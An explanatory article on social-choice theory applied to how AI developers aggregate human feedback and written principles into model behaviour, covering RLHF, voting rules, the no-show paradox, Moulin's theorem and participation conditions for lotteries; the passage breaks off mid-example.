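# Participation incentives in collective processes that set AI model behaviour

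## What is decided about an AI model's behaviour, and who could take part?

A participation incentive is a reason to take part in a collective decision. Voting theorists have long studied these incentives in elections and committees. The subject is now also relevant to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The companies that build these models ask other people how a model should respond, then turn the answers into training data or written principles. Whether anyone outside the company has a reason to answer depends on what the company does with the answers.

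Participants' answers help to set behaviour rules, which are statements or learned tendencies that fix how a model responds in some kind of case. For example, a user might ask how to come off a prescribed sedative without seeing a doctor. The model can answer in full, with a schedule for lowering the dose. It can answer with caveats, describing the dangers of withdrawal and urging the user to call a doctor or pharmacist before changing anything. Or it can refuse. Someone who lives hours from a clinic may want the full answer, and an emergency doctor who has seen people stop such drugs too fast may want the refusal, even if both understand the facts.

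OpenAI has published a rule for similar cases in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists the rule as "Provide information without giving regulated advice". The blogger phosseini summarises an example from the Model Spec in which a user reports dizziness. The assistant may mention dehydration or low blood pressure as possible causes, but it attempts no diagnosis and refers the user to a professional. This is close to the middle option, which somebody had to choose over the other two.

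Developers do not leave everything open to choice. Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes hard constraints, among them a ban on helping with bioweapons, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). Other decisions come long before any response, such as whether to build the system and which data to train it on. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues go through the whole sequence and argue that the public has a legitimate interest at every stage. Preferences about responses enter by two routes, mainly near the end, when the developer adjusts an already capable model.

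### How human judgments get into a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer has a model generate several responses to a prompt and shows people two at a time. Each person picks the response that better meets a stated criterion, such as being helpful. The developer uses many such picks to fit a reward model, a second network that assigns a score to any response, including responses that nobody has judged. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

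The usual formula for the fitting step is the Bradley–Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out in their survey of the field. Write r(y) for the reward of response y. The formula puts the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to z at

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Equal rewards correspond to an even split between two responses, and a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 73 per cent of choices favouring the higher-scoring one. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer the caveated answer about the sedative to the full one, and these are the only two responses, the fitted gap is about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all 100 annotators leaned towards the caveated answer but each chose the full one four times in ten, so the data cannot be used to tell whether annotators disagree with each other or share the same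 uncertainty.

Training can then enlarge the gap. Developers reward the chatbot for high scores and penalise it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one, where r is the response's score and β measures how strongly the developer favours high scores. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, β = 1 yields odds of 3 to 2 for the caveated answer, which happens to match the split among annotators. With β = 10 the odds are nearly 58 to 1, so the model gives the answer that 40 in 100 annotators preferred less than 2% of the time.

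Developers can also use written principles to shape a model's behaviour. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. Anthropic's explainer for an earlier version, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, outlines the original method, in which the model first critiques and revises its own responses using the principles. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the next step, in which a feedback model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two responses marked A and B, and the probability it gives to each letter becomes training data for a reward model. The principles thus replace the annotator's choice between responses, while much of the training process stays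 the same. Azar reports that the 2026 constitution is also used to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses.

### The vote inside the training

A voting rule, broadly defined, is any method that turns participants' preferences into an outcome, so an AI company can use one without holding a ballot. Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF assumes every annotator's choices reflect a single true reward function, apart from noise. When annotators want different things, fitting one reward model to all their choices still combines their preferences, but by a method that nobody chose for that purpose. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, find the same pattern in other learned systems, such as automated auctions.

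Disagreement among annotators can be noise when the question is factual, such as whether two drugs interact, and pooling many judgments is then a sensible way to find the answer. Halpern and colleagues grant that the standard methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. But in the sedative case, people may disagree about whether a chatbot should provide a tapering schedule as well as whether the schedule is medically sound. More data helps with the medical question. To decide whether the chatbot should provide the schedule, the developer needs a way to settle a conflict, and the choice of method can decide the result.

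Conitzer and colleagues show this with 23 voters who rank three options labelled A, B and C. With the three medical responses in place of the letters, their example looks like this:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Full answer | Refusal | Caveats |
| 4 | Full answer | Caveats | Refusal |
| 9 | Refusal | Caveats | Full answer |
| 4 | Caveats | Full answer | Refusal |
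| 2 | Caveats | Refusal | Full answer |

(The people in the top row might think that a hedged answer gives false confidence and is worse than none.)

The Borda rule gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Caveats win with 25 points, against 24 for refusal and 20 for the full answer. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. Caveats have the fewest, with six, and four of those six votes go to the full answer, which beats refusal by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. The full answer beats refusal 12–11, refusal beats caveats 13–10, and caveats beat the full answer 15–8, so the majorities form a cycle. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, the full answer's win over refusal, and refusal wins. The three methods therefore pick three different winners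 from the same 23 people's opinions. This matters for RLHF because, under idealised conditions, the reward model ranks responses as the Borda rule would.

A constitution does not avoid the problem. Bachmann and colleagues treat the drafting as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are possible principles and the winning set is the constitution. They add that in practice a company board might decide, which is also a voting rule, with very few voters. Askell and colleagues credit five named people, several Claude models and many other contributors, and thank external reviewers. Conflicts return when the model applies the text. Respecting the user's choices and preventing harm can lead to different answers about the sedative, and which principle takes priority then depends on how the feedback model interprets them.

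OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", as quoted in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). This is incomplete as a voting rule because someone has to set the weights, and also has to assign numbers to responses such as a refusal and a dosing schedule before they can be averaged.

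### Outcomes, lotteries and efficiency

Chatbots respond partly by chance, so the same question can get different responses. Training therefore sets a lottery, meaning a probability for each possible response. For the sedative question, the probabilities might be 70 per cent for an answer with caveats, 20 per cent for a full answer and 10 per cent for a refusal.

In an ordinary election, one more ballot changes the result only if the race is close. In a lottery, it can shift an option's probability by a fraction of a percentage point, and Aziz (2016), in *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice*, argues that this makes participation more meaningful. His example is a radio channel whose listeners vote on how much airtime each genre of music gets. Conitzer and colleagues also see a fairness case for lotteries, because always giving the same answer to a controversial question leaves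 out one side of the debate. Lotteries suit the medical question less well, because a user who meets a refusal can ask again until the schedule appears.

Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if no other available outcome is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. A lottery is ex post efficient if it gives no probability to outcomes that aren't Pareto efficient. All three medical responses are Pareto efficient for the 23 people above, since each is somebody's first choice. But if the refusal came in two versions, one bare and one with the number of a pharmacist's helpline, and everyone preferred the version with the number, an ex post efficient lottery would never select the bare refusal. Efficiency is a low standard and has nothing to do with fairness. Bachmann and colleagues note that an outcome can be efficient even if it is ideal for one person and terrible for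 everyone else.

### Who gives the input

Paid annotators supply the comparisons in RLHF. Conitzer and colleagues list Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the services researchers and companies have used to recruit them. Annotators follow instructions and are paid the same whichever response they pick. An annotator asked to pick the more helpful response is applying the client's criterion, and may not pick the one she would want a relative to read.

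A developer can also recruit a sample of the public, chosen to resemble some larger population. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing on the methods used to select citizens' assemblies. Public samples can contribute principles as well as comparisons, but the people invited can still decline to take part.

Some people take part as volunteers, without being individually invited. OpenAI published its Model Spec partly so that the public could discuss possible improvements, according to the document's introduction (as copied in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*). Someone who sends in a comment about a model refusing medical questions usually gets nothing in return except whatever effect the comment has, and perhaps some satisfaction at having spoken up.

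Organised groups and their representatives could also take part. In 2026 Anthropic invited 15 Catholic and Protestant leaders to advise on Claude's moral development, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude’s values*. Mois Navon, a rabbi and professor who attended a meeting in April, told the newspaper that the company wanted feedback on its constitution from different wisdom traditions. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy organisations or regulators might represent a public that lacks the technical knowledge to take part directly. Members of a group can share the work of preparing a submission, though they may disagree with what their representative says.

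Many people affected by a behaviour rule belong to none of these categories. Conitzer and colleagues use "stakeholder population" to mean everyone whom the system will affect and whose preferences would ideally count. For the sedative rule, this includes the user, the user's family and the pharmacist who takes the worried call. It also includes people, such as small children, who cannot state a preference and would need a representative. The user probably does not know that annotators once compared two answers to a similar question.

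### Is it worth joining?

If this user hears of a process and could join, we can check whether joining would improve the outcome for her by comparing the lottery over responses when her preferences count with the lottery when they don't, keeping everyone else's input the same. Under some voting rules, she would prefer the lottery in which her preferences don't count. Bachmann and colleagues therefore make it a basic requirement on AI systems that giving one's preferences must never lead to a worse outcome for oneself. This property is called participation.

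Taking part can improve someone's outcome and still not be worth the effort. If the developer picks one participant at random and adopts that person's favourite response, someone who joins 999 others raises the chance of getting the response she wants by at most a tenth of a percentage point. That may not be worth an evening spent reading about sedatives. Payment can make the evening worthwhile without changing the voting rule, so high turnout among paid participants is not evidence that taking part improves anyone's outcome.

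A process can leave nobody worse off for joining and still give participants no influence. A developer could hold a consultation, file the replies and keep the bare refusal whatever the replies contained. Nobody would lose by joining, because nobody's reply would change anything. Bachmann and colleagues note that such a system satisfies anonymity, the requirement that a voting rule treat all participants alike, since it ignores them all equally. They propose participation, the requirement that nobody lose by joining, as a first step towards guaranteeing people a meaningful influence, but the same system satisfies that too. It fails efficiency, which rules out keeping the bare refusal when everyone would prefer the refusal with the helpline number. Aziz treats both participation and efficiency as fundamental goals of collective decisions.

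A process can be efficient and ensure that nobody loses by joining even if one adviser's ranking, with no ties, settles every case. The result is efficient because any change would make that adviser worse off, but nobody else loses or gains by joining. To attract the sedative user, a process needs a stronger guarantee that joining will make her outcome strictly better whenever there is room for improvement.

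## Can people get a worse result by taking part?

Some widely used voting rules don't even guarantee that nobody gets a worse result by taking part. For example, suppose 19 people rank the three responses to the sedative question as follows, and the developer counts the rankings by single transferable vote, which is the same as instant runoff when there is one winner.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
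|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Full answer | Caveats | Refusal |
| 6 | Caveats | Refusal | Full answer |
| 8 | Refusal | Caveats | Full answer |

The full answer has the fewest first-choice votes, so the rule eliminates it and passes its five votes to caveats, which beat refusal by 11 to 8. If two more people join and both rank the full answer first, caveats second and refusal last, the full answer rises to seven first-choice votes. The rule then eliminates caveats, which have six. Those six votes pass to refusal, which wins by 14 to 7. The two newcomers voted sincerely and got their last choice, when they would have got their second if they had not taken part.

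A single ballot is enough to cause the worse result. After the first newcomer votes, the full answer and caveats tie with six first-place votes each. If the tie-break eliminates caveats, the first newcomer's ballot makes refusal win. If it eliminates the full answer, caveats are not eliminated until the second newcomer votes.

Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams described this effect in 1983 and called it the no-show paradox. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Hofbauer, 2019) reproduces their example, which has 1,610 voters and looks like an ordinary close election. Option a gets 501 first places, b gets 500 and c gets 609, so b is eliminated and c wins. If two of the people who ranked a first, b second and c last had not voted, a would have been eliminated instead, and b would have beaten c by 917 to 691.

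Fishburn and Brams studied ballots that help elect the option they rank last. *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* (Duddy, 2013) also covers the opposite case, in which a ballot makes the option it ranks first lose. The no-show paradox is usually defined more broadly, as any case in which someone gets a better outcome by abstaining than by voting sincerely. The participation criterion rules out all such cases.

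### Moulin's theorem

In the example, a majority prefers caveats to each of the other responses, whether or not the newcomers vote, which makes caveats the Condorcet winner. The newcomers increase the majority for caveats over refusal from 11–8 to 13–8. A Condorcet rule, meaning one that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, would have chosen caveats both times. It therefore avoids the problem in this example, though not necessarily in others.

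Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, proved that people can get a worse result by voting than by staying away. With at least four options and enough voters, this happens for some set of rankings under every Condorcet rule that picks a single winner. Moulin's proof needed at least 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, showed that 12 are enough and that 11 are not.

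The difficulty starts when there is no Condorcet winner. The rule still has to pick something, and whichever option it picks, a few more people can arrive whose votes create a Condorcet winner that they like less. One of Brandt and colleagues' arguments shows this particularly clearly. It uses up to 17 people, but nobody ever leaves. It begins with ten people and four options:

| People | Ranking, best to worst |
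|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | D, C, A, B |
| 3 | B, D, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B, D |

The majorities form a cycle. A beats B by 7 to 3, B beats D by 8 to 2, D beats C by 7 to 3 and C beats A by 8 to 2. Suppose that a Condorcet rule satisfies participation, and that it picks A or B here. (Swapping A with D and B with C turns the table into itself, so the same argument covers C and D.)

Two people now join who rank the options A, B, C, D. The winner must still be A or B, because otherwise one of them would have done better to stay away. There are two cases:

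- If the winner is A, let three people join who rank the options A, C, B, D. A is their favourite and was already winning, so participation requires A to win again. But C now beats each of the other options by 8 to 7, so a Condorcet rule has to elect C.
- If the winner is B, let five people join who rank the options B, A, C, D. By the same reasoning B has to win again. But A now beats B by 9 to 8, C by 9 to 8 and D by 12 to 5.

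Either way, the rule must violate one of the two conditions. Brandt and colleagues also use steps in which voters leave, which reduces the number of voters needed for the proof to 12. Adding options that everyone ranks at the bottom extends the result to any larger number of options.

The researchers found these arguments by computer. They wrote the two requirements as a long formula in propositional logic, with a variable for each possible winner in each situation, and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make every clause of a formula true. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, so a formula covering every possible electorate of seven people would need more than 400 billion variables. The researchers therefore began with rules that depend only on the size of each majority. When the solver found no solution for 12 voters, they extracted a small set of clauses that contradicted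 each other. They used the pattern in those clauses to find a more general proof that covers all Condorcet rules and that a person can check by hand.

For up to 11 voters, the solver found a rule that avoids the paradox. The rule is a look-up table with 1,204,215 entries, 99.8 per cent of which agree with maximin. Maximin is a Condorcet rule that picks an option whose worst head-to-head defeat is as small as possible. The remaining differences matter because, with four options, maximin produces the paradox once there are seven voters, however it breaks ties.

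With three options there is no conflict. Moulin showed that maximin with a fixed tie-breaking order then satisfies participation for any number of voters. A developer who offered only a full answer, an answer with caveats and a refusal could therefore elect Condorcet winners without making anyone regret voting. If the developer added a fourth response, such as a referral to a pharmacist, the theorem would apply. The theorem covers only rules that pick one option with certainty, so lotteries may avoid the conflict, and lists of principles need separate treatment.

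Moulin also showed, as Hofbauer recounts, that under any Condorcet rule with a single winner, a new voter can make the outcome worse both for themselves and for an existing voter with the same ranking.

### Why the Borda rule escapes

The Borda rule never produces the paradox. Suppose caveats are winning and someone joins who prefers caveats to refusal. Her ballot gives caveats more points than refusal, so refusal cannot overtake caveats. Only options she likes better than caveats can do that. In the example above, caveats lead refusal by 25 points to 22 before the two newcomers join and by 27 to 22 afterwards.

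The same reasoning works for any scoring rule, which gives each option a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot, never fewer for a higher position, and elects the option with the highest total. Plurality is a scoring rule that counts only first places. The single transferable vote also counts first places, but in rounds, and a ballot that saves a voter's favourite from elimination in one round can eliminate a lower choice that the voter will need later.

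Scoring rules avoid this problem, but they sometimes pass over a Condorcet winner. Suppose three people rank the full answer first, caveats second and refusal last, and two rank caveats first, refusal second and the full answer last. The full answer is the Condorcet winner because three of the five rank it first, but caveats win under the Borda rule by seven points to six. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since nobody ranks caveats last. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Abstention based on Preference Extensions*, say that Condorcet rules otherwise have rather desirable properties, and many voting theorists would be reluctant to give them up.

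A weaker version of Condorcet's requirement is compatible with participation. Hofbauer cites a 1988 result by Ron Holzman that, for four options, replaces the simple majority with three-quarters of the voters. The rule must then avoid, where it can, any option if more than three-quarters of voters prefer the same rival to it. This requirement would allow the choice of caveats in the five-person example, because only 60 per cent prefer the full answer.

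### How often it happens

Moulin's theorem shows that the paradox can occur, but not how often. Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019) estimated its frequency for six Condorcet rules in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions*. In most settings, they generated a million random electorates and checked whether any voter would have gained by abstaining. The rules differ in how they choose when there is no Condorcet winner. Black's rule uses Borda scores, while Baldwin's and Nanson's rules eliminate options with low Borda scores in rounds. Copeland's rule counts head-to-head wins. Tideman's rule is like maximin but adds up all of an option's defeats instead of using only the worst.

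The results depend heavily on how the simulated people form their preferences. The table below gives the highest percentage of affected electorates at any number of voters, taken from the fuller figures in Hofbauer's thesis. "Unrelated" means each person draws a ranking at random. "Spatial" means people and options are random points in a square, and people prefer the nearer options. "Shared" means everyone's ranking is a noisy copy of one underlying ranking.

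| Rule | 4 options, unrelated | 30 options, unrelated | 30 options, spatial | 30 options, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.9 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Baldwin | 3.9 | 35.4 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Nanson | 3.6 | 34.9 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Maximin | 1.0 | 28.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Tideman | 0.8 | 15.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Copeland | 7.0 | 31.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |

With four options, the paradox is uncommon under every rule, even in the worst case, when people's rankings are unrelated. With 30 options, it can affect a third of electorates, but only if rankings are unrelated, which is unlikely in practice. Black's rule is an exception, because under those conditions there is seldom a Condorcet winner, so it nearly always behaves like the Borda rule, which is immune to the paradox.

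In these figures, an electorate counts as affected if even one person in it would gain by abstaining, so the risk to any particular person is smaller. For a fixed number of options, the percentage of affected electorates falls towards zero as more people vote, and the individual risk falls with it, because a single ballot has less effect on the result.

The paradox also appears to be rare in real ballots, though the data are limited. Hofbauer checked 315 sets of rankings in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and found four cases across the six rules, none of them under maximin or Tideman's rule. For instant runoff, *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024) counts two documented no-show paradoxes in a database of 361 elections. It also cites a reason they are rare: they can occur only if the option with the fewest first-place votes has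 at least a sixth of them, so all three contenders need substantial support.

*The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin, 2026) reports a more worrying result for one-dimensional preferences, meaning those that fit on a line. The sedative responses arguably fit on a line, running from the full answer through caveats to refusal, and the worked example above fits this pattern because nobody in it ranks caveats last. One of Mohsin's simulations spaces the options evenly along a line, scatters voters at random and has everyone prefer the nearer options. With 100 voters, the single transferable vote produced a no-show paradox in 32 per cent of electorates with three options, 71 per cent with five and 98 per cent with ten.

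These percentages are not comparable with those in the table, because Mohsin counts an electorate as affected if any group of people, of any size, would all have preferred the result of staying away together. Mohsin's program has access to every ballot when it searches for such a group, whereas the members of a real group would have to find each other and coordinate. The percentages also depend on the spread of opinion. When Mohsin instead made every ranking that fits the line equally likely, which leaves fewer people at the ends, the figures for 100 voters were zero with three options, 11 per cent with five and 45 per cent with ten.

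Under instant runoff, the paradox arises mostly from people at the ends of the line, like the two newcomers in the worked example. Their votes keep an extreme option in the count, and the more moderate option next to it is eliminated before it can collect their support. Condorcet rules avoid the paradox on a line, even when a group stays at home together, because the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. If people who want the outcome further to the left stay at home, the median moves to the right. For a question like the sedative one, a developer who cares about the paradox therefore has more reason to worry about instant runoff than about Moulin's theorem.

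### Does a rare paradox deter anyone?

One might reply that none of this will deter anyone from voting. The sedative user would need to know almost exactly how everyone else will vote to know that her own vote will backfire, and she doesn't.

Some people need only a rough idea of where the options lie and how opinion is spread to conclude that abstaining is more likely to help than to hurt them. Mohsin took 10,000 simulated electorates with five options on a line, removed voters with one particular ranking and recorded whether the new winner was better or worse for them. Suppose the options are model responses ranging from a complete dosing schedule to a bare refusal. For someone who likes the second most permissive response best and the most permissive one next, abstaining alone improved the outcome in 5.5 per cent of electorates and worsened it in 0.9 per cent. When three such people abstained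 together, the figures were 14.1 and 1.2 per cent. For some people nearer the middle, abstaining was more likely to hurt. Voters with one such ranking got a better result in 0.9 per cent of electorates and a worse one in 7.1 per cent.

Still, if any one of these people abstained alone, it made no difference in more than 90% of electorates. The experiment tested only the single transferable vote with opinions on a line, so it does not show that other rules give anyone a similar reason to abstain.

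When people have good information, it is easier to work out whether to abstain than how to lie. Brandl and colleagues point out that checking whether abstaining would help is never harder than working out the result, since it takes one recount without one's own ballot. Someone who wants to misreport a ranking of four options has 23 false rankings to consider, and for some rules and larger numbers of options the search can be infeasible even for a computer. Brandl and colleagues add that people who would think it wrong to lie on a ballot may see nothing wrong in abstaining.

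Taking part can harm a voter even if nobody foresees it. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) describes an artificial rule that uses everyone's ballots to select one voter, whose first choice then wins. Nobody can safely lie under this rule without knowing all the other ballots, because any change to a voter's ballot might stop her from being selected. But an honest voter can get a worse result by taking part, even if she knows nothing about the other ballots, because her ballot may shift the selection to someone whose favourite she dislikes.

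If the developer publishes the rankings, she may also find out later that her ballot gave her a worse result, since anyone can rerun the count without it. The voting theorist Hannu Nurmi, whom Hofbauer quotes, thought that learning this "may be demoralizing" and that it undermines the rationale for voting at all. A participant who discovers that her ballot helped the bare refusal win has a reason to skip the next consultation, even if she could not have predicted the result of this one.

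The objection is largely right, though, for a single person in a consultation of thousands with three or four options. The chance that voting gets her a worse result is tiny, and having to give up an evening is probably a much bigger deterrent. The risk to a single voter is greater in small panels. In the simulations with unrelated rankings and four options, it peaked at between 26 and 30 voters, depending on the rule.

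## What would guarantee that taking part pays?

A person's ranking of the responses is enough to tell whether joining helped her if the voting rule picks a single response, but it may not be enough if the rule sets a lottery over responses. Suppose the sedative user likes the full answer best and a refusal least. She gains if joining makes the full answer more likely and a refusal less likely. If joining makes both more likely, at the expense of the answer with caveats, whether she gains depends on how much she minds a refusal. A designer therefore needs a way to compare lotteries before promising anyone that taking part will benefit them.

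### Comparing lotteries from a ranking

The usual way is stochastic dominance (SD). Write p(y) for the probability that lottery p gives to option y. By stochastic dominance, p is at least as good as q for person i, written p ≽ᵢ q, if for every option x

Σ p(y) ≥ Σ q(y),

where both sums run over the options y that i likes at least as much as x. In words, whichever option she takes as her standard, p is at least as likely as q to give her something that good. If p ≽ᵢ q holds and q ≽ᵢ p does not, p is strictly better, written p ≻ᵢ q.

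With three responses and no ties, this only requires that the better lottery be at least as likely to produce her favourite and at least as likely to avoid her last choice.

An example in Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), *Incentives for Participation and Abstention in Probabilistic Social Choice*, applies to the sedative case. One gamble gives the user a two-thirds chance of the full answer, her favourite, and a one-third chance of a refusal, her last choice. This is strictly better for her than an even lottery over all three responses, because it doubles the chance of the full answer and leaves the chance of a refusal at one third. Compared with caveats for certain, the gamble makes both her favourite and her last choice more likely, so the two are incomparable under stochastic dominance.

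Stochastic dominance has a second meaning in terms of expected utility. Economists usually assume that a person attaches a number, a utility, to each outcome and values a lottery at the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, include a proof that p ≽ᵢ q holds exactly when p has at least as much expected utility as q for every set of utilities that fits i's ranking. For the sedative user, the expected utility of p minus that of q is

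(u(full) − u(caveats)) × (extra chance of the full answer) + (u(caveats) − u(refusal)) × (extra chance of avoiding a refusal).

Both utility gaps are positive because they follow her ranking. If neither extra chance is negative, the total can't be negative. If one is negative, the total is negative under utilities that fit her ranking but put nearly all the weight on that gap. Suppose she values the full answer at 1 and a refusal at 0, which makes the gamble worth 0.67 to her. A guaranteed answer with caveats is better than the gamble if she values it at 0.9 and worse if she values it at 0.1, yet her ranking is the same in both cases.

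This suits a developer who sees only which responses people prefer. Brandl and colleagues call it quite unrealistic to assume that anyone knows the participants' utilities, since people are often unsure of their own preferences between lotteries. A developer could ask people to state their utilities as numbers, but Brandt (2017) warns in *Rolling the Dice* that such numbers tend to be arbitrary.

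### Three promises to an invited person

Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer used stochastic dominance to define three grades of participation. Let R be the rankings of everyone who takes part, R₋ᵢ the same rankings without person i's, and f the voting rule, which produces the lottery f(R) from R. Each grade is a condition that must hold for every person and every possible set of rankings.

- **SD-participation:** f(R₋ᵢ) ≻ᵢ f(R) never holds. The promise is that abstaining is never surely better.
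- **Strong SD-participation:** f(R) ≽ᵢ f(R₋ᵢ) always holds. The promise is that joining is never worse.
- **Very strong SD-participation:** f(R) ≽ᵢ f(R₋ᵢ) always holds, and f(R) ≻ᵢ f(R₋ᵢ) holds whenever any lottery at all would be strictly better for i than f(R₋ᵢ). The promise is that joining is strictly better unless there is nothing left to gain.

Suppose that without the sedative user, the lottery would give a 30 per cent chance of a full answer, 40 per cent of caveats and 30 per cent of a refusal. The table shows four things that could happen if she joined.

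| Full answer | Caveats | Refusal | Compared with abstaining | Grades that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 40% | Strictly worse | None |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | Incomparable | SD-participation only |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | The same | SD-participation and strong |
| 31% | 40% | 29% | Strictly better | All three |

The incomparable case shows that SD-participation is a weak guarantee. Joining lowers her expected utility from 0.66 to 0.59 if she values caveats at 0.9, on the same scale as before, but raises it from 0.34 to 0.51 if she values them at 0.1. A developer who offers only SD-participation assures her just that nobody could prove from her ranking alone that she should have stayed away.

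Strong SD-participation removes this risk whatever her utilities are. It makes voting a weakly dominant strategy, so she doesn't have to guess how anyone else will vote. But a process can satisfy this condition even if her vote has no effect, for example if the developer files away all replies and keeps the bare refusal.

Very strong SD-participation excludes that developer and the process in which one adviser's ranking settles every case. No reasonable rule that picks one response with certainty can satisfy it, because a single ballot usually leaves the winner unchanged. A lottery can respond to every ballot, and Brandt points out that the condition is achievable because the gain can be arbitrarily small. For instance, if a process adopts the favourite of one randomly chosen participant, the thousandth person to join still gains slightly. The guarantee covers only her chances, so she can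 improve them by joining and still get a refusal.

A single odd set of utilities is enough for a rule to fail the strong grade, which is a real drawback if it excludes an otherwise attractive rule. Brandt says of a parallel condition on lying that a rule can fail it because of "contrived and highly unlikely" utilities. But the utilities that make the gamble a bad deal are quite ordinary for someone who would accept almost any answer and for whom a refusal could be dangerous. A developer inviting strangers cannot tell who these people are, so promises that depend on knowing their utilities are of little use.

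### When a lottery wastes an improvement

A process can satisfy participation and still produce a lottery that everyone would exchange for another. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer therefore study participation alongside three efficiency conditions. Unanimity requires that an option gets probability one if it is everyone's single favourite. Ex post efficiency requires that an option gets no probability if another is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. SD-efficiency applies the same idea to whole lotteries. A lottery p is SD-efficient if no lottery q satisfies q ≽ᵢ p for everyone and q ≻ᵢ p for at least one person.

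SD-efficiency implies ex post efficiency, because moving probability from a Pareto-dominated option to the option that dominates it makes the lottery better for someone and worse for nobody. Ex post efficiency implies unanimity, because an option that everyone ranks first dominates all the others.

A lottery can be ex post efficient without being SD-efficient, as Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer show with four people and four options:

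| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b, d |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

No option Pareto-dominates another. For instance, the first three people prefer a to c, but person 4 prefers c to a. An even lottery over all four options is therefore ex post efficient. Yet all four people strictly prefer an even lottery over just a and b. Everyone ranks one of c and d second and the other last, so moving the probability of c and d to a and b shifts a quarter from each person's second choice to their first, and another quarter from their last choice to their third.

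The same move improves any lottery that includes both c and d, even at one per cent each. More generally, whether a lottery is SD-efficient depends only on which options have a positive probability, as Brandl and colleagues explain in their 2016 paper. A computer can check SD-efficiency quickly by solving a linear program.

A developer who settles a dispute between two SD-efficient proposals by randomising can end up with a lottery that is not SD-efficient. In this example, choosing c for certain is SD-efficient, since any change would risk something worse for person 1 or person 4. Choosing d for certain is SD-efficient for a similar reason. But tossing a coin between c and d is not, because everyone would rather toss it between a and b.

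### Counting which lottery is likelier to win

Stochastic dominance often gives no answer. The main alternative, pairwise comparison (PC), always gives one. Imagine drawing one outcome from p and, independently, one from q. A person prefers p if p's outcome is more likely to be the better of the two than q's is. Formally, p is at least as good as q if

Σ p(x)q(y) ≥ Σ q(x)p(y),

where both sums run over all pairs in which she prefers x to y. The sedative user would therefore take the gamble over caveats for certain, because the gamble gives her something better two times in three.

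Pairwise comparison needs only a ranking, and it agrees with stochastic dominance whenever stochastic dominance ranks one lottery above another. In *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) describe it as minimising regret, since the person picks the lottery less likely to leave her wishing she had picked the other.

There is also a theoretical argument for assuming that people compare lotteries by pairwise comparison. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, when a group ranks three or more options, only a dictatorship can both respect unanimous preferences and compare any two options without regard to the others. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) avoid this result by letting the group compare lotteries and allowing its preferences to form cycles. They show that when there are at least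 four options, people may rank them in any order, and everyone counts equally, Arrow's conditions can be met only if each person compares lotteries by pairwise comparison. This gives theorists a reason to want people to have such preferences, but it isn't evidence that people do.

The most serious objection is that pairwise comparison ignores how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. In *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015) represent these preferences by scoring every win as +1 and every loss as −1. Someone who ranks a full answer first, an answer with caveats second and a refusal last must then prefer a 51 per cent chance of the full answer and a 49 per cent chance of a refusal to a guaranteed answer with caveats, even if a refusal would be dangerous for them.

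Pairwise comparison can also go round in circles. Brandl and Brandt give an example for someone who ranks four options a, b, c, d:

- p gives c for certain.
- q gives a with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5.
- r gives b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 2/5.

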